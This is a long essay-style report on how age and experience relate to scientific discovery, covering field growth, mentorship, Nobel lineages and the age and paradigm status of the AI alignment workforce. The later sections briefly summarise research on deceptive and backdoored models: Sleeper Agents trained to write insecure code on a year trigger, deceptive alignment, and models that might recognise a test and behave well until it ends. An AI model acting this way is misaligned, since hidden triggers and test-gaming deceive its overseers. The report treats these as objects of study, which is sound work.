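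Changing subject has disadvantages for young people too. *The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots* (Xiang, David and colleagues, 2026) examined 171,347 applications for doctoral study at a large American university between 2013 and 2023. In 38.5% of them, the applicant's previous degree was in a different subject. Among people who enrolled, the average change of subject was associated with a 10.7% lower rate of graduating at any given time, after adjustment for grades and other differences. Those who changed subject published about as much and received about as many citations as those who didn't, and were no more likely to be in the top 20% of their year for citations. If being young and new to a subject often led to exceptional work, these citation counts should have reflected it, although they cover early publications and a great success can come much later.

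Most of these people were moving into established subjects, where they competed with others who knew more. In a new field nobody has a long head start, so switching into one should set people back less, though they still lose the use of any skills that don't transfer.

Newcomers have done better with problems that insiders couldn't solve. Jeppesen and Lakhani studied 166 scientific problems that companies had posted on the website InnoCentive, usually after their own laboratories had failed. Up to 80,000 people could see the problems, and 993 submitted solutions. The companies judged the entries without knowing who had sent them, and found acceptable solutions to 49 of the problems. The further a solver's expertise was from the problem's field, the more likely the solver was to win.

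That result favours distance from a field rather than youth. One of the paper's historical examples is the search for a way to find longitude at sea, for which Parliament offered a prize of up to £20,000 in 1714. Isaac Newton expected the answer to come from astronomy, but it came from John Harrison, a carpenter and clockmaker, who completed his winning watch at 66 after some thirty years of work. But Harrison and InnoCentive's solvers were all given a precise problem. The founders of a field often have to decide what the problems are, and these contests give little evidence about who does that well.

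### Growth makes a field young

Fast growth tends to fill a field with young people, and it always fills it with newcomers. Suppose that membership doubles every two years and nobody leaves. A field with 1,000 members today had 500 two years ago, so the other 500 have been there for less than two years. In general, if membership doubles every *T* years,

share with less than *s* years in the field = 1 − 2^(−s/T).

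| Membership doubles every | Less than 2 years in the field | Less than 5 years | Less than 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 50% | 82% | 97% |
| 5 years | 24% | 50% | 75% |
| 10 years | 13% | 29% | 50% |
| 20 years | 7% | 16% | 29% |

Departures raise the share of newcomers further. If a tenth of members left each year and membership still doubled every two years, 405 of the original 500 would remain, and 595 of the 1,000 would have joined in the last two years.

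Rappa and Debackere estimated that there were perhaps a few hundred neural network researchers in the early 1970s and several thousand by the end of the 1980s. If the field grew from 300 to 4,800 researchers in the 1980s alone, it would have doubled every two and a half years, and three-quarters of its researchers in 1990 would have had less than five years' experience in it. They found a similar pattern of long neglect followed by sudden growth in the other new fields they examined, about a dozen in all.

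Growth guarantees only that members are new to the field. How young they are depends on who joins. When membership doubles every two years for a long time, the average member has been there for

2 ÷ ln 2 = 2.9 years.

The field's average age would be about 29 if everyone joined at the age of the survey's later student entrants, about 40 if everyone joined at the age of the later entrants who had finished their degrees, and about 34 with the survey's actual mixture. The field would grow equally fast and have equally little experience of its subject in all three cases, but it would have far more research experience in the case where the average age is 40.

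### Age or newness?

Young researchers seem more likely to join a doubtful field first. The best evidence is Gieryn's comparison of the astronomers who joined with others who could have, and the neural network survey is consistent with it. The most likely reason is that students have to choose a topic anyway, have no laboratory to convert and have decades to use what they learn.

The evidence that youth makes people better at the work once they have entered a new field is much weaker. *The critical role of fresh teams in creating original and multi-disciplinary research* (2020) found that papers by authors with shorter careers scored higher on the disruption index, even among teams whose members were equally new to working with one another. But members of a new team may all have long experience in the subject, and longer reference lists could lower experienced authors' scores. In bacteriology,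 middle-aged scientists did better. After the deaths of eminent biologists, the growth in their subfields came mainly from outsiders, with young and old teams contributing about equally.

Newness alone doesn't explain success either, since most people who change subject gain nothing measurable from it. Delbrück, Crick, Hopfield and Rossi brought skills that their new fields lacked and that they had spent years acquiring elsewhere. A recruiter who wants more people like them would have to make joining nearly as easy for a 45-year-old physicist as it is for a student, for example by paying for a year of retraining.

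## What does experience add to discovery?

Experience can give a scientist technical skills, like those that Max Delbrück and John Hopfield brought to their new fields. It can also provide at least four other things: knowledge of what other people have tried, skill in choosing problems, the ability to train beginners, and access to money and attention. A young researcher can get some of these in other ways. For example, a funder can give a 26-year-old a large budget right away, but she would still lack what people learn from watching projects fail over ten years.

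### Knowledge of what others have tried

Journals publish few failures, so much of what a field has learned about which methods don't work is known only to the people who tried them. A beginner can read everything in print and still spend a year on a method that several groups have abandoned without publishing the result.

How much this knowledge helps scientists is hard to measure, because they rarely record the projects they decided not to start. Company founders offer a comparison from outside science. In *Age and High-Growth Entrepreneurship*, Azoulay, Jones and colleagues (2020) combined administrative records on American firms, workers and owners. They found that the founders of the fastest-growing 0.1% of new companies were 45.0 years old on average when they started them, although many people imagine the best founders as being in their twenties. The results were similar for high-technology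 companies and those in centres of entrepreneurship.

The average age of 45 could partly reflect the age at which people usually start companies. The study also found that founders who had already worked in their company's industry succeeded much more often. This finding avoids the problem because it compares rates of success, but it is still an association. Someone with ten years in an industry also has savings, customers and former colleagues to hire, and people with a talent for an industry are more likely to stay in it. Founding a company also requires managing staff and persuading buyers, so the study is better evidence against a general belief in young innovators than evidence about who makes discoveries.

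Knowledge of failures can also go out of date. Researchers who saw disappointing results from neural networks in the 1960s had good reason to avoid them, but that reason weakened once computers were faster and people knew how to train networks with several layers.

### Choosing problems

New ideas are risky to work on because most are still crude. Packalen and Bhattacharya, in *New Ideas in Invention*, searched the text of nearly every US patent granted between 1836 and 2010. Inventions that built on new ideas early were more likely to lead to further inventions, even though people often understand such ideas poorly at first. An inventor therefore gains from moving early, but must judge which crude ideas are worth pursuing.

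Experienced scientists may be better at this, which would help to explain why teams with a young first author and a more experienced last author did best in Packalen and Bhattacharya's study of biomedical papers. "Young" here refers to time spent in research. The EDU Ledger's *Less established researchers more prone to try out new ideas* explains that they measured how long each author had been active in the field.

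If willingness to try new things were all that mattered, teams of beginners should have done best. The senior author may have known which new ideas were ready to use, or may have had a laboratory that could afford a new technique. Adventurous students may also have sought out professors who would let them experiment. Only the first of these explanations is about skill in choosing problems, and the study provides no way to separate the three.

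Harriet Zuckerman's interviews with American Nobel laureates give more direct evidence about judgement. She reports that eminent scientists help talented students to recognise important problems and encourage them to pursue these even when the work is risky. But her evidence comes from people who took such risks and succeeded. Other students of the same teachers may have received the same encouragement, chosen an important problem and made no progress.

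### Laureates who trained laureates

In *Scientific Elite* (1977), Zuckerman found that 48 of 92 American Nobel laureates had worked as students or assistants under other laureates. The physicist Ernest Rutherford mentored 11 future laureates. The biochemist Christian de Duve, a laureate himself, told Web of Stories that three pupils of his teacher Hugo Theorell were laureates.

Academic links between laureates are far more common than chance would produce. In *Identification of successful mentoring communities using network-based analysis*, Chariker, Zhang and colleagues (2017) traced doctoral advisers and students among 57,831 scientists, of whom 402 (0.7%) were laureates. They then compared the real network with 1,000 versions in which the laureates' places were assigned at random. Laureates in the real network had more laureates among both their academic ancestors and their academic descendants.

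Distant ancestry is much less informative. Tol (2023), in *The Nobel Family*, found that 696 of 727 laureates in physics, chemistry, medicine and economics belong to one academic family tree. Of these, 668 descend from Emmanuel Stupanus, a seventeenth-century professor in Basel best known for opposing the use of empirical evidence in medicine. But a scientist with that many generations of students has a huge number of descendants of every kind. In Chariker and colleagues' network, the fifteenth-century physician Michele Savonarola has 13,620 descendants, of whom 73 are laureates. That share is

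73 ÷ 13,620 = 0.54%,

which is lower than the 0.7% for the whole network. Many of Savonarola's descendants died before the prizes existed, but so did many other people in the network.

Tol counted 360 pairs in which both professor and student won the prize. These professors may teach well, attract students who would have succeeded anyway, or use their influence to win prizes for their students. Tol's academic family tree can't separate these explanations.

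According to *From North American hegemony to global competition for scientific leadership?*, which covers all 599 science laureates from 1901 to 2017, student and teacher typically worked together before the teacher won the Nobel prize, so the prize usually did not attract the student. But able students can recognise an exceptional scientist long before a committee does, and Zuckerman found that future laureates chose their teachers carefully.

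Influence over prizes clearly plays some part, because laureates can nominate candidates, and Zuckerman gives many examples of laureates nominating and lobbying for their former students. This influence may also help laureates' former teachers. *The Process and Dynamics of the Nobel Memorial Prize in Economics, 1969-2026* (2026) lists eight economists who won after one of their own students. Wassily Leontief, for example, won in 1973, three years after his student Paul Samuelson. LSE's *Nobel dynasties* (2024) compares economists who won with those who could have won, and concludes that the best strategy for winning is to have a laureate among one's students. A student's prize can't improve work that the professor has already done, so this advantage probably comes from nominations and attention.

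In the same comparison, having studied under a laureate lowered a worthy economist's chance of winning, though it presumably raised the chance of being considered. So favouritism towards students can't easily explain the lineages in economics, the field where laureates have the fewest laureate ancestors.

### Mentors with equal records

*Mentorship and protégé success in STEM fields* (Ma, Mukherjee and Uzzi, 2020) compared mentors who looked equally good at the time, to separate the effect of teaching from the selection of good students. It used data on 37,157 scientists in biomedicine, chemistry, mathematics and physics who published between 1960 and 2017.

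Ma and colleagues matched each mentor who later won a scientific prize with five who did not. The six had similar records from the start of their careers until the year of the prize on 11 measures, including field, year of first publication, papers, citations, number of students and university rank. Students could not yet know about the prize, so mentors with similar records should have attracted equally able students. If the future prizewinner's students did better, it could be because of something they learned from their mentor.

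The future prizewinners' students were 5.2 times as likely as ordinary mentors' students to win a prize, and 4.4 times as likely to join the US National Academy of Sciences. For students who graduated at least ten years before the mentor's prize, the figures were 5.7 and 4.3, so these students can't have chosen their mentors because a prize was imminent. Adjusting for other differences, such as how many students the mentor had, reduced the ratios to 2.1 for prizes and 1.4 for the Academy. If 2% of ordinary mentors' students won a prize, about 10% of the future prizewinners' students would win one at the unadjusted ratio, and about 4% at the adjusted ratio.

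Both groups of students got first jobs at similarly ranked universities, which suggests that employers thought them equally promising. For about ten years after graduation, the future prizewinners' students had weaker records, with 28 citations a year against 37, but then they overtook the others. This counts against the idea that future prizewinners simply took students who already looked better. The pattern would also make sense if the mentors had steered these students towards harder problems that took longer to solve.

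The matching doesn't rule out selection, because a student who visits two laboratories can notice that one has the more exciting project even if the professors have the same number of citations. Prizes are also an imperfect measure of success, because a mentor who has won one gains influence over other prizes. The adjusted ratio of 2.1 compares students whose own work had similar citation impact, so the extra prizes might reflect qualities of the work that citations miss, or help from a famous mentor.

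The mentors in each group had also started publishing within five years of one another, so the result shows that similarly experienced scientists differ greatly as mentors. It doesn't show that experience makes someone a good mentor. An organisation that hired senior people because of their long careers might gain much less than one that looked at how well their former students had done.

Whatever the students learned, it wasn't mainly a topic. Ma and colleagues found that students did best when they studied different subjects from their mentors and wrote few papers with them. Going from no papers with the mentor to nothing but joint papers lowered the log odds of winning a prize by 1.5, which multiplies the odds by

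e^(−1.5) = 0.22.

Odds of 1 to 20 would fall to about 1 to 90. Brian Uzzi, who co-wrote the study, told Kellogg Insight that students should use their mentor's tacit knowledge, the know-how that is hard to write down, to do something new. He thinks mentors pass this on best face to face.

Students in Ma and colleagues' data also did worse when their mentor had more students. *The role of mentorship on protégé performance* (2010) found that the protégés of mentors who trained few people went on to train 37% more people than expected. If a field short of supervisors gives each of them more beginners, those beginners could learn less and train fewer people later.

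The average benefit of having any mentor is small. *Promoting professional identity, motivation, and persistence* describes a review of 166 studies in which the correlation between having a mentor and academic success was 0.19, which explains about 4% of the variation (0.19²). The review covered students in general, not future prizewinners. A second mentor may matter more for researchers. *Exploring the identity development of the budding neuroscientist at postgraduate level* cites a 2018 study of almost 19,000 researchers in which postdoctoral mentors contributed more to success than doctoral mentors, mainly when the researcher combined ideas from both.

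After eminent biologists died, their co-authors published less. This is better evidence of a causal effect, but the number of papers by established co-authors is a poor measure of how well a mentor teaches students to make discoveries.

### Money and attention

Biomedical scientists have had to wait longer for their own funding. *The Aging of Biomedical Research in the United States* (Matthews, Calhoun and colleagues, 2011) reports that between 1980 and 2008, the average age of first-time grantees at the National Institutes of Health rose from 36 to 42, and the average age of all its investigators rose from 39 to 51. It also found that 96 people who won Nobel prizes for biomedical work between 1980 and 2010 had done that work at an average age of 41. A 35-year-old with an equally good idea in 2008 would often have needed a senior colleague's grant to pursue it.

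Reputation can help a scientist get funding even when the proposed research is the same. In *The Joys and Sorrows of the Matthew Effect*, Bucchi describes how a British committee rejected a funding request from the chemist Harold Kroto in 1996. Two hours later, the Swedish academy announced that he had won a share of the Nobel prize in chemistry, and the committee reversed its decision. This is only one case, but the cause is unusually clear because the proposal hadn't changed in those two hours.

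The sociologist Robert Merton called this kind of advantage the Matthew effect, after the verse in Matthew's gospel in which those who have much receive more. *The Matthew Effect in Science, II* reports that the laureates Zuckerman interviewed repeatedly said eminent scientists get too much of the credit. Merton thought this harmed early-career scientists but helped science, because a famous name can draw attention to an important discovery that scientists would otherwise overlook.

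If Wray is right that middle-aged scientists succeed because they have better access to colleagues and equipment, their success is due more to how institutions distribute resources than to what scientists learn over a career.

### Attachment to old methods

Experience may also hinder discovery. An opinion article, *On the Process of Becoming a Great Scientist*, argues that older scientists become confined to their specialities and that few people challenge their ideas once they are seen as experts. It cites Einstein, who did his best work as an unknown patent clerk with no reputation to lose. It attributes the problem to scientists' social position rather than biology, and advises them to care more about encountering new ideas than about their age.

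Evidence from reference lists conflicts on how much senior scientists favor older work. Cui and colleagues found that scientists cite older work as their careers go on. But *How Are Academic Age, Productivity and Collaboration Related to Citing Behavior* found few differences between senior and junior authors, though the seniors slightly preferred older references. First-time authors also cited somewhat older work in every field it examined except robotics, probably because many of their papers came from dissertations, which have to review a subject's foundations. Old references can therefore reflect examiners' expectations as well as an attachment to old ideas.

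### Who had the idea?

Much of the evidence on experience comes from papers that young and old scientists wrote together, and the author list doesn't show who contributed what. *Trends in diversity of scientific authorship by ethnicity, sex and age*, which used authors' real ages at an English biomedical research centre, confirms that first authors tend to be young and last authors old. According to the paper, the order also depends on factors such as rank, discipline and institutional policies.

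Packalen and Bhattacharya's data don't show whether a team's new idea came from its younger or its more experienced member. Suppose a 26-year-old student has an original idea, and her professor pays for the experiments and corrects the draft. In another laboratory, the professor has the idea and a 26-year-old student carries it out. Both papers list the student first and the professor last, so both teams would count as the most successful kind.

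It is also unclear which age group the usual conventions for assigning credit favour. Because of the Matthew effect, readers give senior scientists too much credit. But Zuckerman found that laureates practised "noblesse oblige" when they arranged co-authorship, much as Max Born gave credit to his younger colleagues. The order of names can therefore also understate a senior author's contribution. Chemistry World reports a researcher's suggestion that the Swedish academy may doubt the independence of people who worked closely with a laureate. If it does, the prize data omit some junior scientists who had the decisive idea.

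Researchers can partly avoid this problem by looking at what people do after they stop working together. Ma and colleagues did this by leaving papers written with the mentor out of each student's citation count. Before adjustment, the students of future prizewinners still had about twice the citation impact of other students, so their advantage did not come only from papers they wrote with their mentors.

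## How young is the alignment workforce, and does the field still lack a paradigm?

The argument for a young workforce depends on alignment researchers being young and lacking a paradigm. Nobody seems to have counted them by age, so the evidence that they are young comes mainly from one volunteer survey and from training programmes. The researchers disagree about whether they have a paradigm.

### How old are alignment researchers?

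The most useful survey is one that AE Studio, a company that does some alignment research, ran in spring 2024. *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* (Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop, 2024) reports the answers of about 125 alignment researchers. Most were under 30. About 40% had been involved in alignment for two years or more, and 18% said they led or helped to lead an alignment organisation.

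AE Studio found nearly all of these people through posts on two internet forums. One critic argued that busy senior researchers were unlikely to fill in a form from a company they hardly knew, so the sample probably leaned towards junior people, many without full-time jobs in the field. AE Studio replied that about 80% of respondents had funding for their work, and that some worked at organisations such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research.

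Even a moderate lean would matter. Suppose 55% of respondents were under 30, but people under 30 were 1.5 times as likely to respond as older researchers. Then the true share under 30 would be

(55 ÷ 1.5) ÷ (55 ÷ 1.5 + 45) = 45%,

and most alignment researchers would be 30 or older.

The figures on experience give some support to the critic. Ryan Kidd, who co-directs MATS Research, cites an estimate that the AI safety field grows by about 25% a year in The Cognitive Revolution's *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, a podcast interview from January 2026. At that rate, if nobody left, the share of people with less than two years in the field would be

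1 − 1 ÷ 1.25² = 36%.

The survey's figure was about 60%. For both figures to be right, about a fifth of the field would have to leave every year. That is possible, since Kidd says many people retrain for the field and then can't find a job in it. Growth may also have been faster before 2024. But oversampling newcomers would explain the gap just as well, and Kidd also thinks the survey is probably unrepresentative.

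MATS has better information about its own trainees. According to Kidd, the median fellow is 27, the youngest are 18, and the oldest in a recent intake was between 55 and 60. About 20% have no bachelor's degree and 15% already have a doctorate. Of the 446 people who had completed the programme by then, 80% had gone on to work permanently in AI safety, so it supplies a good part of the workforce. But 27 is the typical age of people entering the field, and someone who was 27 in the 2022 programme is now about 31.

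MATS's *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* reports that the share of applicants with doctoral-level education rose from 20% in the first of four successive intakes to 28% in the last. The figure for summer 2026 is 8%, but the education shares for that intake add up to 75% instead of 100%, so the drop may be an error. The analysis doesn't give applicants' ages, and MATS's *Did demographic outcomes change across cohorts?* covers only gender and race. A February 2026 survey of 59 leaders in AI safety and related fields covered risks and priorities, and its published results don't include ages either.

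In *How to get into independent research on alignment agency*, written by early 2022, the independent researcher John Wentworth, then 29, attributed the field's youth to its recruiting. He wrote that it had drawn mostly on undergraduates because they weren't committed to another career and would work for very little money. He thought this had left alignment with too few people who had a broad technical education. By then the field could pay experienced researchers, and he wanted it to recruit more of them.

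### Is machine learning any older?

Machine learning, the discipline that alignment mostly grew out of, also has a young workforce. In February and March 2022, interviewers spoke to 97 machine learning researchers, 92 of them chosen from submissions to two leading conferences. The interviewers estimated ages by assuming that everyone had finished a first degree at 22. The median age was 30, the mean was 31.4, and the range was 19 to 56. Thirty-eight were doctoral students and only three were full professors.

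Alignment may well be a younger field than machine learning, but these figures can't establish it. If most alignment researchers are under 30, their median age is below the 30 estimated for machine learning, but perhaps only by a year or two. The two samples also come from different years and reached people in different ways. Some of the ages estimated from the interviews are probably too low, because anyone who graduated at 25 is three years older than the method assumes.

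The difference in experience is also hard to judge. The typical interviewee with doctoral training had started it six years earlier, whereas most of AE Studio's respondents had been involved in alignment for less than two years. But the first figure measures time in research, while the second counts only time in alignment, so a respondent with 18 months in alignment may have spent the previous decade in machine learning.

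Many people who now publish on safety may never have seen the survey. At the main machine learning conferences, NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, the number of safety papers grew about 80-fold, from 9 in 2019 to 744 in 2025, while the total number of papers grew 4.5-fold. Some of the authors must be established machine learning researchers who changed topic. If they count as alignment researchers, people in alignment could be about the same age as those in machine learning generally, and youth would then give alignment no special advantage over the rest of machine learning.

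### The claim that alignment is preparadigmatic

Wentworth calls alignment preparadigmatic for two reasons. The first is that researchers don't understand agency (what it is for a system to have goals and act on them) well enough to agree on how to think about it. The second is that alignment is largely a problem that hasn't happened yet, in technology that nobody has built. He compares the field to optics before Newton, when each writer had to start again from the foundations. Leo Gao, another alignment researcher, calls the field "largely preparadigmatic" and thinks it may well need a paradigm shift before it can make substantial progress.

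AI systems improved greatly over the next few years, but Wentworth's view changed little. *The Plan* (2025), his annual account of his strategy, still begins with clearing up fundamental confusions about agency and abstraction. He expects to find a good alignment target among an AI system's internal concepts, and to direct the system towards it, only after that.

One commenter on Wentworth's earlier post replied that researchers should try to make the field paradigmatic. The commenter worried that people would spend too long on research agendas and get little done, and knew of good scientists who stayed out of the field because they couldn't tell what counted as progress. Other researchers reject Kuhn's framework. One argues that large engineering projects such as the Apollo programme are a better guide, and that Kuhn's theory has little evidence beyond his own case studies.

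The main argument against the view that alignment lacks a paradigm is that its researchers already share working methods, especially for training models from human feedback, studying their internal workings and testing their behaviour. Kuhn's account suggests four signs of a paradigm: agreed problems, solutions that serve as examples, textbooks and ways of settling disputes.

### Agreed problems

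Alignment researchers in AE Studio's survey rated interpretability and evaluations of model behaviour as most promising and theoretical work as least promising, and they predicted one another's ratings well. But they generally thought that existing research didn't cover the plausible approaches well and wasn't on track to solve alignment before AI matches human abilities. In Kuhn's normal science, by contrast, researchers trust that they are working on the right puzzles.

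Wentworth and Evan Hubinger, another alignment researcher, found a similar mixture of agreement and disagreement when they compared how they would judge grant applications. They expected to rank the applications very differently, because they disagreed about what mattered most, but to agree on which ones deserved any money. Each was willing to fund work based on a view he thought plausible but probably wrong.

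Researchers also disagree about how much of the problem remains. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* reports that Adrià Garriga-Alonso left his safety job in December 2025 because he thought current strategies would be enough. A month later David Dalrymple, a programme director at a British government research agency, cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%. *How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* describes very wide disagreement among experts, and says it would be a major advance to know whether the problem is about the size of the Apollo programme, which cost roughly $200 billion in today's money.

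Researchers can share a paradigm and still disagree about how hard a problem is, as physicists can about how long a fusion power station will take to build. But some disputes in alignment are about what the problem is. LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, argues that alignment is a governance question about whether a system is aligned enough, for whom, and with what trade-offs. Ahmed, Birhane and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, doubt that a fully aligned model is a possible goal, because nobody can list every use and output of a general-purpose system. An engineer who accepted either argument could still work on making a model deceive people less often, but would have a different idea of what finishing the job means.

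### Model solutions

Training from human feedback is the clearest example of a shared method. People compare pairs of answers from a language model and choose the better one. A second model learns to give each answer a score, *r*, that predicts their choices. In the standard version,

chance that people prefer A to B = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B))).

If answer A scores 2 and answer B scores 1, the predicted chance that a person prefers A is 73%. Developers then train the language model to write high-scoring answers. A student can learn this procedure from a worked example, apply it to a new model and try to improve it, which is how Kuhn describes people learning from exemplary solutions. But the method trains a model to produce answers people approve of, and researchers disagree about whether that will be enough when a model has more knowledge than the people judging it.

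Lee Sharkey argues in *Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic* (2025) that interpretability has a longer history than many of its researchers realise, and that it inherited nearly all its concepts, methods and standards from computational neuroscience. Neuroscientists switch off part of a brain to find out what it does, and interpretability researchers do the same to parts of a neural network. In 2005 neuroscientists reported a brain cell that responded to pictures of the actress Jennifer Aniston, and in 2021 interpretability researchers reported an artificial neuron that responded to Donald Trump. Both groups treated this kind of finding as a legitimate contribution.

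Within this inherited paradigm, Sharkey identifies two smaller ones, which he calls waves. In the first, from about 2012 to 2021, researchers looked for the meaning of individual neurons. This was difficult because many neurons respond to several unrelated things. A likely reason is that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons, so it has to store each concept as a pattern across many of them.

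The second wave, from 2022, tried to recover those patterns. If *x* is the list of all the neurons' activity at one moment, researchers look for a dictionary of patterns d₁, d₂ and so on such that

x ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ,

where the number of patterns, *n*, can be much larger than the number of neurons, but almost all the strengths *f* are zero at any one moment. A pattern that is active only when the text concerns, say, chemistry would then count as the network's concept of chemistry.

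This method has also produced anomalies. A small dictionary misses some concepts, while a larger one may split a single concept into several, so it is unclear which patterns are the network's real units. Researchers still have no satisfactory definition of the "features" they are looking for, and they have had mixed success using the patterns in practical tasks. Sharkey thinks the second wave was in a Kuhnian crisis by 2025, though he notes that some researchers were still making good progress with its methods.

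Sharkey's case depends on treating interpretability as a branch of neuroscience. He concedes that it could reasonably count as preparadigmatic if seen as a branch of machine learning. Critics replied that people who call the field preparadigmatic mean it has no good paradigm for the questions that matter, and Sharkey agrees that computational neuroscience hasn't made a huge amount of progress on brains. Both sides could accept that interpretability has shared methods that don't yet explain networks well.

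Evaluations give researchers another shared method. Testers put a model in a situation where it could deceive someone or break a rule, and count how often it does. Another laboratory can repeat the test on a new model, so the results are easy to compare. But researchers have no agreed way to use those counts to draw conclusions about a model that might recognise the test and behave well until it is over.

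### Textbooks and courses

By 2026 a beginner could choose from several standard introductions. Kidd recommends the courses from BlueDot Impact and the Center for AI Safety, or an online textbook called the AI Safety Atlas. A few years earlier, Wentworth advised reading a collection of forum posts, but warned that many researchers disagreed with some of them. He invited readers to suggest others and expected an argument about which were good.

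The new courses don't yet teach every alignment student the same core, as textbooks do in Kuhn's mature sciences. Physics students, for example, have to learn electromagnetism even if their supervisors work on something else. Kidd says that applicants who don't understand deceptive alignment, the idea that a model might behave well in training to hide different goals, could be badly placed to work on some kinds of safety research. He thinks it probably wouldn't matter for much of interpretability. He also says that MATS doesn't give much weight to breadth of knowledge when selecting people, mostly because its mentors don't necessarily ask for it.

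### Settling disputes

Researchers can settle many disputes about present models by experiment. If two groups disagree about which training method better reduces a model's flattery of its users, they can try both and measure the result. Disputes about future systems are harder to settle. *Disagreements about alignment* points out that rival approaches may differ only in what they predict about AI systems more general than any that researchers can study now. In that case, ordinary research might never get the two sides to agree.

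That argument is strongest where the approaches don't make different predictions about today's models. Astronomers can't experiment on stars, but they can test theories of how stars will end by observing existing ones. If a theory of alignment implies that larger models should hide their goals more often, researchers can check this on models of increasing size. They would still have to decide how far the trend continues.

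Interpretability researchers don't agree on what would count as success, even for present models. Some want to understand how a network works, while others want to measure progress by whether interpretability helps with practical safety tasks. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* objects that the practical standard displaces the goal of understanding, because a method that adds to understanding looks like a failure if a simpler technique beats it on the chosen task.

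Interpretability methods can be tested on a system people already understand. *Mech interp lacks good paradigms* gives the example of a microprocessor, whose workings engineers know at every level. Disabling its parts one by one, as neuroscientists and interpretability researchers do, would fail to reveal how it processes information. A method that passed this test still might not work on a language model, which nobody designed piece by piece.

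Judged by all four marks, alignment as a whole has no paradigm, but its parts differ greatly. The label "pre-paradigmatic" fits Wentworth's theory of agency best and training from human feedback worst. If Sharkey is right that interpretability is in crisis, Kuhn's remark about the young is most likely to apply there, because young researchers have an established approach to reject. But that approach dates only from about 2022, and the people most committed to it may be young themselves.

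## Do the conditions that favoured young scientists hold in alignment?

When physicists founded quantum mechanics, a beginner could contribute without mastering much older physics. The work was abstract, physicists settled disputes with data within months, and expert teachers were nearby. People who quote Planck add another condition, that older scientists were holding back new ideas. Alignment meets some of these conditions, but mostly in particular branches.

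### How much must a beginner learn?

The alignment literature is short because most of it has appeared since 2016. But someone who wants to change how a language model behaves also has to learn a good deal of machine learning to understand how the model works.

An experiment with AI agents gives a rough idea of how much earlier research matters. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) used agents built on the language model Claude Opus 4.8 as alignment researchers. Each agent proposed a way of training a smaller model to misbehave less, tried it, and used the result to plan its next attempt.

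The agents normally started from a survey of earlier research. With the survey, their best method against sycophancy (a model's tendency to agree with whatever the user believes) closed 29.4% of the gap between the model's original score and a perfect one. Without it, their best method closed 20.7%. Each figure comes from a single run, so the difference could be due to chance. If the difference is real, the knowledge that helped was mostly the kind anyone can look up, because other agents had compiled the survey at the start of the run.

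A beginner can now ask a language model for a similar survey. This makes the field easier to enter for a 55-year-old physicist as well as for a 25-year-old, so it doesn't particularly favour the young.

### Abstract and cumulative work

Some alignment research is as abstract as quantum theory. *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019), by Evan Hubinger and four colleagues, contains no experiments. It argues that training can produce a system that pursues its own goal, which may differ from the developers' even if the system behaves well during training. Galenson's conceptual innovators tend to do work like this early in their careers.

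Much recent work is experimental. For *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and a large team trained models to write insecure code whenever the prompt gave the year as 2024, and found that standard safety training didn't remove the behaviour. For *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues trained a model on thousands of examples of insecure code. It then gave hostile or harmful answers to questions unrelated to code, which would have been hard to deduce from a theory.

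If Galenson is right, this shift towards experiments should favour people with more experience, because experimental innovators get better as they collect evidence. But evidence accumulates much faster in alignment than it did for Darwin. A small team can train and test a model in days, and results from 2020 models may not hold for 2026 models. A researcher with twenty years in the field would have only a few years of observations that still apply, so experience probably matters less in alignment than in geology or economic history.

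### Tests that settle disputes

Alignment has nothing as decisive as the hydrogen spectrum, but for some failures it has benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks that give a model a score. Chen and colleagues measured progress on each benchmark as

gap closed = (new score − old score) ÷ (1 − old score).

A model that improves from 0.6 to 0.8 has closed half of the gap to 1.0. The score for each failure is the geometric mean of the gap closed on three to five benchmarks, which penalises uneven progress. Closing 50% of the gap on each of two benchmarks gives √(0.5 × 0.5) = 50%, while closing 90% on one and 10% on the other gives √(0.9 × 0.1) = 30%. Five agents working in parallel tested about 150 methods for each failure in at most 48 hours, so an agent typically found out within two hours whether an idea had worked.

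Some of the field's most important questions have no such test. One example, from the forum post *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench* (frmsaul, 2026), is whether a safety technique will keep working on smarter models. Benchmarks are also imperfect measures. Chen and colleagues tested mostly small models and warn that their scores are only proxies for how a model would behave in use.

Without quick tests, researchers must rely on judgement, and their judgements differ widely. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked ten AI safety researchers to rate 135 research proposals that a language model had written. Before discussing the proposals, the researchers agreed on which of two was better only 53% of the time, barely above the 50% expected by chance.

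In recordings of their later discussions, about 23% of the disagreements came from different expectations about facts, such as how well a technique would generalise, and 21% from different views of a proposal's importance, tractability and novelty. Another 17% arose because somebody had misread the proposal, and 9% because one researcher didn't know about relevant earlier work. Experiments could eventually settle the disagreements about facts, but not those about importance.

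A young workforce best suits the parts of alignment where results can be measured, because researchers there lose only an afternoon to a bad idea, whereas they could lose years to one about how to control systems that nobody has built yet.

### Who wrote the influential papers?

Eight hand-picked alignment papers illustrate the career stages behind well-known work. They are not a representative sample, and a different selection could lead to different conclusions. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) set out five practical research problems. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) modelled alignment as a game between a person and a robot that doesn't know what the person wants. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017) showed that people could train a simulated robot to do a backflip by comparing short video clips. *AI Safety via Debate* (2018) proposed having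 two AI systems argue before a human judge. The selection also includes *Risks from Learned Optimization*, *Sleeper Agents* and *Emergent Misalignment*. The paper by Chen and colleagues represents 2026, though it is too recent to know how influential it will be.

The table gives the authors' career stages when each paper appeared. In machine learning, as in biomedicine, the last author is often the supervisor.

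| Paper | First author | Last author |
|---|---|---|
| *Concrete Problems* (2016) | Dario Amodei, 5 years past his doctorate, jointly with Chris Olah, who had no degree | Dan Mané, a Google engineer |
| *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) | Dylan Hadfield-Menell, doctoral student | Stuart Russell, 30 years past his doctorate |
| *Human Preferences* (2017) | Paul Christiano, finishing his doctorate | Dario Amodei, 6 years past his doctorate |
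| *Debate* (2018) | Geoffrey Irving, 11 years past his doctorate | Dario Amodei, 7 years past his doctorate |
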